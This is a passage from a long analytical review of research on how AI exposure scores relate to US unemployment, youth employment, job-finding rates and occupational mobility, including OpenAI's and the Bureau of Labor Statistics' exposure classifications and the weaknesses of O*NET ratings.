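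The baseline matters because education and skills could affect both a job's exposure and its workers' chances of being unemployed. Adding the scores to the baseline explains a further 18.3 percentage points of the variation, or 43 per cent of what the baseline left unexplained. At the state level, the combination also raised the explained variation in total unemployment rates by 16.8 per cent and in job separations (people quitting or losing jobs) by 20.2 per cent. These state-level gains are proportional, so they are not comparable with the 18.3 points.

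The proportional gain was 58.8 per cent for a third outcome, change in the skills that an occupation requires. But even the direction of the relationship varied between single scores. Required skills changed more in occupations that rated high on the machine learning score and less in those that rated high on Felten and colleagues' measure, although both scores come from surveys of gig workers.

### Fit and forecast

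The combined model predicts unemployment in the sense that the exposure scores improve its results on data it was not trained on. Besides fitting the model to all the data at once, Frank, Ahn and Moro trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had 100 tests. The improvement in these tests rules out the possibility that the extra predictors only fitted noise.

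If the tests set rows aside at random, as is usual, they are much easier than forecasting. The model might have to estimate unemployment risk for office workers in Ohio in March 2014 after training on the same group in February and April. A forecast would fix the weights using data up to, say, 2015 and then predict 2016 to 2020. Another demanding test would leave out a whole occupation group and predict its unemployment from the others.

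Results on such tests would probably be worse. Computer use became a stronger predictor of unemployment risk until 2016, then a weaker one, and by 2020 it was associated with lower risk, perhaps because people who worked on computers could work from home in the pandemic. Weights fitted in 2015 would have missed that reversal. Several of the scores also came out between 2016 and 2019, too late to have forecast most of the decade. Frank, Ahn and Moro acknowledge that they applied every score to every year.

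The unemployment data also divide workers into only about 22 broad occupation groups. Eleven numbers per group can describe much of the average difference between so few groups, whatever the numbers measure. A fixed score also contributes the same amount every month, so it mostly accounts for lasting differences, such as construction workers' frequent spells without work, and not for a rise in unemployment when a technology arrives. Frank, Ahn and Moro make a good case against relying on any one score. They make a weaker case that "automation shapes US unemployment", as the published abstract puts it, and they say that they have not established causation.

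### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that language models affect employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to September 2025. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment by age within each group.

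Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 per cent from late 2022, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent. In less exposed jobs, the young did about as well as their elders. The headline figure, a 16 per cent relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs, comes from a comparison within firms. An invented firm shows how this works:

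| Young workers at one firm | Late 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed jobs | 100 | 76 | −24% |
| Least exposed jobs | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Exposed relative to unexposed | 1.00 | 0.84 | −16% |

If the firm had lost a big customer and cut both groups by 10 per cent, the ratio would have stayed at 1.00. The regression removes any shock that changes both groups by the same proportion in a given firm and month. It can't remove a shock that hits one kind of work within a firm, such as a decision to cancel software projects but keep the warehouse running. The paper gives the fall as 15 log points in its introduction, which is about 14 per cent (1 − exp(−0.15)), and as 16 per cent in its abstract.

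Other findings are also consistent with AI causing the declines. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate work and grew in those where people mostly use it for assistance. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. Exposure to language models had not predicted young workers' employment in earlier years, even during the pandemic. Pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the young fared worst because AI may replace codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books, more easily than other kinds.

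In August 2026, *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that the gap for young workers had kept widening through mid-year, but found no widespread job displacement across the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the figures monthly. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found that employment declines were associated with exposure only among younger workers, and inferred that any effect on overall unemployment was slight.

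Studies of unemployment are less consistent. A 2025 report from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, tested five exposure measures and found little sign of disruption. According to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, three of the measures showed no detectable difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. A researcher who used a single score could therefore have reported a small effect or none, depending on the score.

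In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might be widespread enough to have a measurable effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate. This is good evidence against a large jump in graduate unemployment. It doesn't contradict the payroll results, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and works in a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

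### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Critics soon offered explanations other than AI for the payroll figures. Google economists blamed interest rates, and others pointed to remote work and overhiring in the technology sector (Fortune, 2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in exposed fields are struggling but consider it a mistake to attribute this to AI. The main problem with that explanation is timing, since the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and AI models could do little office work that year, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

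In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to examine when unemployment risk changed in exposed occupations. They averaged Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings within each of 22 occupation groups, which gave exposure scores from 0.069 for construction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work. Workers in more exposed groups normally have a much lower risk of unemployment. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

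They then let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate. Their model shows a large effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release without this term, but when it is included, the post-release terms are no longer significant and add less than 0.001 to R-squared. Rates and AI use both rose in 2022 and 2023, so their effects may be hard to separate, but the data also include a smaller rise in rates before 2020, which provides additional evidence.

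Unemployment claims don't cover people who have never had a job, so the group also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, but this gap opened before ChatGPT's release. Using university syllabuses, the group found that students who had taken courses with more exposed content had shorter job searches after the release, and higher starting pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. This is evidence against the idea that AI has made those skills worthless. However, the pay figures are a company's estimates, and students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways employers value.

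Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen responded to the interest-rate argument in February 2026, eight months before the current version of that study. Their paper, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accepts that interest rates affect employment in general but argues that existing evidence doesn't support them as a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

The strongest evidence for an AI effect is that the decline is concentrated among young workers in jobs where AI automates work, and that it appears within firms. It also kept growing into 2026, whereas the effects of a shock in 2022 should eventually fade. But the decline began before its supposed cause, at the same time as a known shock, and unemployment risk in exposed occupations levelled off just as AI use began to grow rapidly.

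Both sets of findings can be true, because they largely concern different people. A firm that stops hiring graduates but keeps its staff will employ fewer 22-year-olds without adding anyone to the unemployment rolls. AI can't easily explain why the decline started in early 2022. Employers might have acted on expectations of AI, but that would not explain why risk stopped rising once they could use the tools. Interest rates are a poorer explanation for the gap among young workers, because it was still widening four years later. The evidence is consistent with a downturn that began for other reasons and AI has since prolonged for new entrants, but no study has yet measured how much each contributed.

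### Slower hiring and rising unemployment

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

Steady-state unemployment is 3.2 per cent when the job-separation rate is 1 per cent and the job-finding rate is 30 per cent. It rises to 4.8 per cent if the job-finding rate falls to 20 per cent and the separation rate stays the same.

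*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported in November that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used Webb's score to divide workers into four groups. The groups' rates of leaving unemployment had historically risen and fallen together, but they have diverged since 2023, with the largest decline among the most exposed.

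Borovičková and Macaluso also found that the fall was unusually steep for people with stable work histories. Their monthly chance of finding a job dropped by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, compared with 2 points for a group that is unemployed more often. The decline was modest for people new to the labour force. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI mainly shuts out beginners, because new entrants have no previous occupation and so no exposure score. The figure for them combines people looking for work as programmers with people looking for work as waiters.

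High interest rates would also slow hiring, so these results don't establish what caused the slowdown. Kaymak's comparison starts in late 2022, after the deterioration that Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues describe had begun. In a follow-up article, *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure an "important but not dominant factor".

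Employment figures for particular occupations are also mixed. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Combined employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Equitable Growth, a research organisation, reports that a tracker of unemployment claims in California showed increases among highly exposed workers who were also highly educated, or who worked in San Francisco or in technology. It also reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no effect of language models on national employment or wages.

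### Why an exposed occupation can grow

Even a perfect exposure score would not predict employment by itself, because employment also depends on how much customers buy. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *A*, the price falls in proportion, and demand has a constant elasticity *e* (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, for small changes). Sales are then multiplied by A^e, and the number of workers needed changes by

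new employment / old employment = A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If AI makes workers 25 per cent more productive, *A* is 1.25. The same gain in productivity then has opposite effects depending on demand:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% |
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | +12% |

Bank tellers are the standard example of employment growing despite automation, because their numbers rose after cash machines were introduced. Suppose a bank has 100 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,000 in all, and each branch needs only 15 once it has cash machines. If the number of branches stays the same, 500 jobs disappear. If cheaper branches lead the bank to open 40 more, it employs 2,100 tellers. It would need about 33 more branches to keep teller employment at 2,000.

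Frank, Ahn and Moro, however, suggest that some of the original 2,000 tellers may have been good at counting cash but poor at selling loans, and that the bank may have replaced them with people who could sell. Total employment would rise even though some workers had lost their jobs. They measured unemployment claims because growth in an occupation does not show that its existing workers kept their jobs.

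Adoption costs are another reason exposure may not lead to job loss. Suppose software saves a clerk ten hours a week, worth $300, but needs four hours of checking, worth $120, and a $50 weekly subscription. The employer gains $130 a week per clerk. If connecting the software to the firm's records costs $20,000, a firm with one clerk needs almost three years to recover the money, while a firm with 20 clerks needs about eight weeks, even though the clerks in both firms have the same exposure score.

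Regulation can prevent adoption. Court reporters are among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but most American jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic's researchers agree that a language model could speed up the task, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it. They list legal limits, specialised software and the need for human checking among the reasons such tasks may be slow to change.

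Whether AI replaces workers or assists them is partly the employer's choice. The payroll study is the best evidence that this difference affects employment, since young workers' employment fell only where people mainly used AI to automate work. But the researchers had to infer how people used AI from users' conversations with Claude, which are hard to classify as automation or assistance.

### OpenAI's attempt to include demand

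OpenAI has tried to add these factors to an exposure score. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which the company published in April, sorts about 900 American occupations by exposure, how much the job needs a person, and how strongly demand would respond to a lower price.

| Group | Share of jobs | Exposure | Need for a person | Growth in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High | Weak | Too small or unclear |
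| Will reorganise | 24% | High | Strong | Too small to offset productivity |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High | Varies | Large enough |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |

In this scheme, a job needs a person if it requires physical work, someone must take legal responsibility, or its value depends on a human relationship. Richmond uses the groups to show where pressure may appear first and says they "are not job-loss forecasts".

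The framework considers more useful factors than an exposure score does, but its values for them are mostly a language model's guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated how much each occupation needs a person. It also estimated how much more of the occupation's output customers would buy over two or three years if the price fell by 10 per cent. Richmond calls the demand estimates largely consistent with economic research. For teachers, however, GPT-5.4 gave elasticities of 0.30 to 0.45 (ignoring the sign), while the study Richmond cites found 0.72.

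The groups are also hard to apply consistently. The framework puts software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which would suggest that the occupation will grow with AI. But OpenAI's own summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), uses them as an example of a job that will reorganise. The framework defines that group by demand too weak to offset higher productivity.

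OpenAI sells the technology it is assessing, so it has an interest in how people see the effects on jobs. However, it reports that unemployment since early 2024 has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those rated most at risk under its framework, which doesn't support using the framework to predict unemployment. ChatGPT use is about three times as common in the high-risk group, which supports the exposure part of the framework but doesn't test its predictions about demand.

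### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories

The US government now publishes a classification too. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics released in August 2026 with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035, place 831 occupations in four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The bureau didn't rate any jobs itself. It combined five existing sources:

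| Source | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Links between AI applications and abilities | Theoretical |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that a language model could do in half the time | Theoretical |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same, as rated by GPT-3.5 | Theoretical |
| Anthropic | Tasks that appear in Claude use | Observed |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Work activities that appear in Copilot use | Observed |

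The bureau converts each source's scores into percentile ranks, so that 0.8 means an occupation scores higher than 80 per cent of the others. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.3 has medians of 0.8 and 0.5. A clustering algorithm uses the two medians to sort occupations into the four groups. About 5 per cent of the ranks are estimates that fill gaps in the sources.

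Medians keep one outlying score from deciding an occupation's category, but they also hide disagreement between scores. Observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same median as two ranks of 0.5. Frank, Ahn and Moro's combined model did well by giving each score its own weight, so the differences hidden by the bureau's medians may contain useful information.

The bureau offers the categories as extra information for people comparing occupations as they plan careers. It warns against reading them as forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, AI adoption or the replacement of workers. A very high rating means only that a job is more exposed than others, not that AI can do most of it, and a low rating doesn't mean a job is safe. The categories don't distinguish automation from assistance. The theoretical sources also assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so they are a poor guide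 to what current systems can do.

The bureau expects employment to grow in some occupations with very high exposure and fall in others. Customer service representatives and web developers are among the 206 occupations in that category, according to TechInformed. The bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5 per cent, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, and that of web developers to grow by nearly 4 per cent. These projections don't test the exposure categories, since 2035 is years away. They also assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. The bureau departs from that assumption only where it finds convincing evidence, so faster change than in the past would make the projections wrong.

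### Where displaced workers can go

Skill profiles can also help show what happens to workers after a technology reduces demand for their occupation. People move most easily to jobs that need similar skills. If those jobs are exposed too, moving doesn't help much.

Three invented jobs, rated from 0 to 1 on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, illustrate the problem.

| Job | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal | Distance from accounts clerk | Exposure to language models |
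|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – | High |
| Paralegal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | High |
| Electrician | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.83 | Low |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The clerk could become a paralegal fairly easily but would face the same technology there. Electrical work is safer from language models, but the clerk has few of the skills it needs.

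Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, builds this idea into an economic model. Fan condensed about 200 O*NET elements into the same three kinds of skill and used GPT-4o to classify 19,200 tasks by whether AI could carry them out. About a third were classified as exposed. These tasks were concentrated in cognitive jobs, while older kinds of automation were concentrated in manual ones. In each case, the affected occupations require similar skills.

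Fan then estimated how readily workers change occupations when relative pay changes. The elasticity was 3.12 when Fan treated all occupations as equally easy to move between, so a 1 per cent rise in an occupation's relative pay would attract about 3 per cent more workers. Allowing for skills lowered the elasticity to 1.10 for moves between jobs that require different skills. Most of the mobility in the first estimate therefore comes from moves between similar jobs, which do little to help workers when a technology affects all of those jobs.

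In the long-run version of the model, workers recover only about 20 per cent of their wage losses by changing occupation, and the clustering of exposure reduces mobility by a third. In a version that follows workers over time, changing occupation offsets about half the losses from gradual automation, but only about a third if AI spreads as widely as automation by 2030.

These figures come from simulations, not records of people who lost work to AI. Fan estimated mobility from how workers responded to earlier automation, which mostly affected manual jobs, and found that cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones. Office workers may therefore have more options than factory workers had. The model also assumes a fixed set of occupations, so displaced workers can't move into new ones. If Fan is right about the clustering, it could be one reason unemployed people from exposed occupations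 now take longer to find work, but neither Kaymak nor Borovičková and Macaluso tested this.

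## What O*NET ratings miss

Like all the exposure scores, Fan's estimates of how easily workers can change occupations depend on how well O*NET describes those occupations. Its task lists have gaps, some profiles are much older than others, and the rating scales don't always suit the arithmetic that researchers do with them. Some of these faults only make real relationships look weaker, but others could push scores consistently up or down.

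### A database built for careers advice

O*NET's intended uses, such as careers advice, don't require a rating of how easily a machine could do a job. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010) points out that every use of O*NET depends on which elements it includes.

O*NET's coverage is uneven. About 38 elements concern physical, sensory and perceptual demands, but very few concern information technology. At least a dozen concern general thinking, such as critical thinking, deductive reasoning and analysing data, and the ratings for a typical pair of these elements have a correlation of about 0.7 across occupations. Averaging or clustering the whole database therefore counts much the same demand a dozen times.

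Researchers have had little choice but to use O*NET. The National Academies' 2010 review panel knew of no close substitute for it as a source on what American workers do.

### Telemarketers and a mechanical ranking

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder tried to use O*NET to identify which American jobs could move abroad, another purpose it was not built for. Jobs that require meeting customers in person are hard to move, but O*NET's work activity "communicating with persons outside the organization" does not single them out, because it also includes telephone calls and email. It therefore rates as important for editors and telemarketers, who could easily work from another country.

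Blinder decided to read the job descriptions and rank occupations by judgement. As a check, he also built a ranking from ratings alone, using five elements that suggest personal contact: maintaining relationships, caring for others, working directly with the public, selling or influencing, and social perceptiveness. The score for occupation j is

S(j) = Σ I(i, j)^(2/3) × L(i, j)^(1/3)

where I and L are the importance and level of element i. A low score means that a job should be easy to move. The table gives some of the largest disagreements among 259 occupations, with 1 as the easiest to move.

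| Occupation | Rank by judgement | Rank from O*NET ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 8 | 208 |
| Proofreaders | 8 | 234 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 14 | 256 |
| Furniture finishers | 207 | 7 |
| Gas plant operators | 242 | 41 |

The formula counts a telemarketer's selling as personal contact, although it happens by telephone. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.16. That figure makes the formula look somewhat worse than it is, because Blinder had already excluded 526 occupations that he considered tied to a place, such as child care workers and nurses, and the two methods would probably have agreed on many of those.

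Ranking jobs by judgement also has problems. Blinder hired a human resources professional to rank the jobs independently. He and the professional agreed on whether a job could move at all for 73 per cent of occupations, compared with about 52 per cent expected by chance. Blinder reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.79, but the counts in his table give 0.44. Among jobs that both considered movable, their rankings had a correlation of 0.38.

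Blinder also criticises a ranking by the economist Lori Kletzer that rated lawyers and judges as 96 per cent tradable and data entry keyers as 7 per cent. Kletzer inferred tradability from an occupation's geographic concentration, so these odd results show a problem with mechanical rankings in general, not with O*NET. The telemarketer example is more relevant to automation research, because two of Blinder's five elements, caring for others and social perceptiveness, are also among Frey and Osborne's nine.

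### Tasks missing from the lists

Scores built from tasks avoid some of the vagueness of skill ratings, but they depend on complete task lists. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that O*NET's questionnaires list tasks already associated with an occupation, so they are better for confirming or dropping known tasks than for discovering new ones.

For *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to interview 132 workers in six occupations about their daily work. They condensed the resulting 2,726 task reports into 202 statements, which another 318 workers rated for relevance and importance. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that this doesn't mean the statements are now in the public database.

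According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), the new lists matched 75 per cent of the 118 tasks that O*NET had for these occupations. The new lists also included 58 revised descriptions and 79 tasks that O*NET lacked. The researchers then tested both lists on material they had not used to build TaskNet.

| Test material | Covered by TaskNet | Covered by O*NET |
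|---|---|---|
| Tasks reported by other workers | 89% | 79% |
| Activities in job advertisements | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The first test probably favours TaskNet, since people describing their work to researchers are likely to mention similar things. Job advertisements are a more independent test, and TaskNet has almost no advantage on them, even though its lists are 70 per cent longer.

About 30 of O*NET's tasks also had no match in the interviews. Some may be obsolete, but others may not have come up because there were only 22 interviews per occupation on average. If one worker in 20 does a task, there is about a 32 per cent chance (0.95²²) that none of 22 interviewees does it.

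In a research post that EconoTimes cites, the company Mercor attributes only five new or changed tasks to AI, including prompt design and the review of AI-generated legal material. Most of the tasks missing from O*NET's lists are therefore probably ordinary work that had been left out.

When the researchers recalculated AI exposure with the new lists, some estimates rose and others fell. Adding missing tasks changes an occupation's score unless they are exposed at the same rate as the listed ones. Suppose O*NET lists 20 tasks for an occupation and 10 are exposed, giving a score of 50 per cent. Interviews then add 13 tasks, about the average number per occupation in the study. If 3 of the new tasks are exposed, the score falls to 13 out of 33, or 39 per cent. If 10 are exposed, it rises to 61 per cent.

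Gaps in the task lists could affect skill ratings too, because the analysts who supply them work from written descriptions of the job.

### Profiles of different ages

O*NET replaces ratings for only some occupations at a time, so a single release contains profiles from different years. The second complete set of new ratings was not ready until 2013, five years after the first. A new release may contain few new ratings. For release 28.2, O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists changes only to related occupations, tools and technology, and the number of decimal places in the published error figures.

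The age of a rating matters because jobs change while their titles stay the same. Job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 suggest that routine work declined at least as much because occupations changed as because workers moved between them. Two jobs that had changed in the same way would look different if O*NET had surveyed one in 2018 and the other in 2025. A comparison of two releases can also show no change for an occupation just because nobody resurveyed it, which is a good reason to use only occupations with recent data, as Sampson does.

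Each row in O*NET's *Task Statements* has a date. For example, the tasks of human factors engineers are dated August 2024. A researcher could use these dates to drop old profiles, or to test whether a result is the same for old and new ones.

Job advertisements offer more current data than O*NET. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, object that O*NET updates its data infrequently and relies on small samples. They built software that finds O*NET tasks, tools and skills in advertisements, and applied it to more than 155 million of them. However, advertisements describe what employers want from recruits, which may differ from what existing staff do, and they provide little information about jobs filled by word of mouth.

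### One average for everyone in the job

O*NET averages its respondents' answers, treats differences between them as measurement error, and doesn't release the individual answers. But many of the differences are real. The survey by Bick and colleagues found this for AI use, and Arntz and colleagues argued it in their challenge to the 47 per cent estimate. Blinder had the same problem with customer service representatives, some of whom work by telephone while others travel to meet customers. He split them into four equal groups and gave each a different rating.

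The published standard errors allow a rough check. For a simple random sample, the standard deviation of the answers is

standard deviation = standard error × √(number of respondents)

Suppose 25 workers rate an activity and the average is 3.0. If they all answered 3, the standard error is 0. If about half answered 1 and half answered 5, the standard deviation is about 2, the standard error is about 0.4, and the average describes almost nobody in the occupation. The larger standard error shows that the workers disagree but not which workers gave which rating, so a researcher can't use it to give the two groups separate exposure scores.

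### Two ratings that mostly agree

The importance and level ratings overlap heavily. Across 809 occupations in the first complete database, the average correlation between them was 0.92, and for about a fifth of the elements it was 0.98 or more. A trial before the launch had found a similar overlap, but the designers kept both scales. Part of the overlap is automatic, because an element that is not important for a job gets a level of 0.

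O*NET's importance and level ratings usually give similar rankings, so choosing one over the other does little harm. The similarity matters more when a formula multiplies the two ratings, as the AI Occupational Exposure index does. If one ability scores 0.8 on both scales and another scores 0.4 on both, the first is rated twice as high but gets four times the weight (0.64 against 0.16). Multiplying the ratings is therefore close to squaring one of them, and a job's highest-rated abilities dominate its score. Blinder's formula avoids this because its exponents, two thirds and one third, add up to 1.

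### Scales with unequal steps

Averaging ratings or computing ordinary correlations treats each step on a scale as the same size. O*NET's examples for speaking make that doubtful, because the gap between levels 4 and 6 looks much larger than the gap between levels 2 and 4. Level 2 is explaining tourist attractions, level 4 is interviewing job applicants, and level 6 is arguing a case before the US Supreme Court.

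Suppose one job needs level 4 in both speaking and writing, while another needs level 2 in speaking and level 6 in writing. Both average 4. If the step from 4 to 6 is really three times as large as the step from 2 to 4, the 6 should count as 10, and the second job's average rises to 6.

The extreme examples also discourage high ratings. In the first complete database, only 81 of 130,249 level ratings were 6.5 or above, and fewer than 2 per cent were 5.5 or above. Very demanding jobs therefore get ratings close to those of moderately demanding ones. Any measure that compares AI's abilities with the level a job requires could then make the hardest work look closer to what AI can do than it is.

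Weighting tasks by importance raises a similar problem. Lee and colleagues, for example, give a task rated 4 for importance twice the weight of a task rated 2, although the scale doesn't define a 4 as twice as important as a 2. They also had to drop 846 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks because they had no valid importance rating.

The scale for how often workers do a task runs in seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Using the step numbers as weights would count an hourly task seven times as much as a yearly one, although a full-time worker does it about 2,000 times as often. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, instead estimate how often each of 12,495 tasks occurs and divide by the total for the occupation:

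task share = task frequency / sum of all task frequencies

The method solves the problem of unequal steps by introducing a strong assumption. Its shares equal shares of working time only if all the tasks in an occupation take equally long, but an accountant's annual audit may take weeks and a routine email two minutes.

A simpler precaution is to use only the order of the ratings. Blinder warned that his index was ordinal, meaning that an occupation scored 100 is easier to move abroad than one scored 95, but not 5 per cent easier. He used rank correlations to compare rankings.

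### American profiles in other countries

Many countries have no equivalent of O*NET, so researchers often average American scores over local employment, as Frank and colleagues did for American cities. This assumes that bookkeepers do the same work everywhere, even where firms still keep paper ledgers. Suppose bookkeepers are 5 per cent of a country's workers, and their true exposure to language models is 0.4 but the American score is 0.8. This occupation alone then raises the estimated national average by 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percentage points. If most office work in a poorer country involves fewer computers than in the United States, such errors add up instead of cancelling out.

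Researchers can adjust for differences between countries with the method of Arntz and colleagues, which applies the American relationship between reported tasks and exposure to workers' survey answers in other countries. Two bookkeepers in different countries can then get different scores. But the method assumes that a given answer, such as using a computer every day, means the same for exposure in both places. Collecting ratings in each country would avoid this assumption but cost much more.

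### Which faults weaken correlations and which bias them

Random errors in ratings make a relationship look weaker than it is. In the next table, AI use rises exactly in line with the true importance of writing, so their correlation is 1. The errors in the rated column average zero.

| Occupation | True importance of writing | Rated importance | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 1 | 2 | 10% |
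| Cook | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Clerk | 3 | 4 | 30% |
| Lawyer | 4 | 3 | 40% |

With the rated figures, the correlation falls to 0.6 and R-squared falls from 1 to 0.36. In a large sample, if the errors are unrelated to the true values, the general rule is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that is real. A true correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.8 give an observed correlation of 0.54.

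Small samples mostly add noise to the ratings, and the mixed results from TaskNet suggest that missing tasks do too. Noise does more harm in a regression on several overlapping skills. If O*NET measured writing less accurately than reading, the regression would attribute part of writing's effect to reading, and reading's coefficient could be too large.

Other faults are more likely to push scores in one direction.

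| Fault | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Social elements that include telephone and written contact | Makes remote service work look too safe on scores that treat social skills as protection |
| Old profiles | Understate exposure to language models if jobs have since moved towards computer work |
| Few ratings near the top of the level scale | Understates how far the most demanding jobs are from what AI can do |
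| American profiles in poorer countries | Overstates exposure to language models |
| More replies from educated workers | Overstates mental demands, and so exposure to language models |

The last bias is plausible but hard to measure. In the first round of data collection, about 70 per cent of eligible workplaces agreed to take part and 65 per cent of their selected workers replied, so the overall response rate was a little under half. The questionnaires require a lot of reading, and sampling through employers probably misses some casual and temporary workers. The bias would affect ratings of knowledge, work activities and work context, but not skills and abilities, which analysts now rate. O*NET asks respondents about their education, but an extensive search of its reports up to 2016 found no breakdown of the answers. Without one, outside researchers can't correct for the bias.
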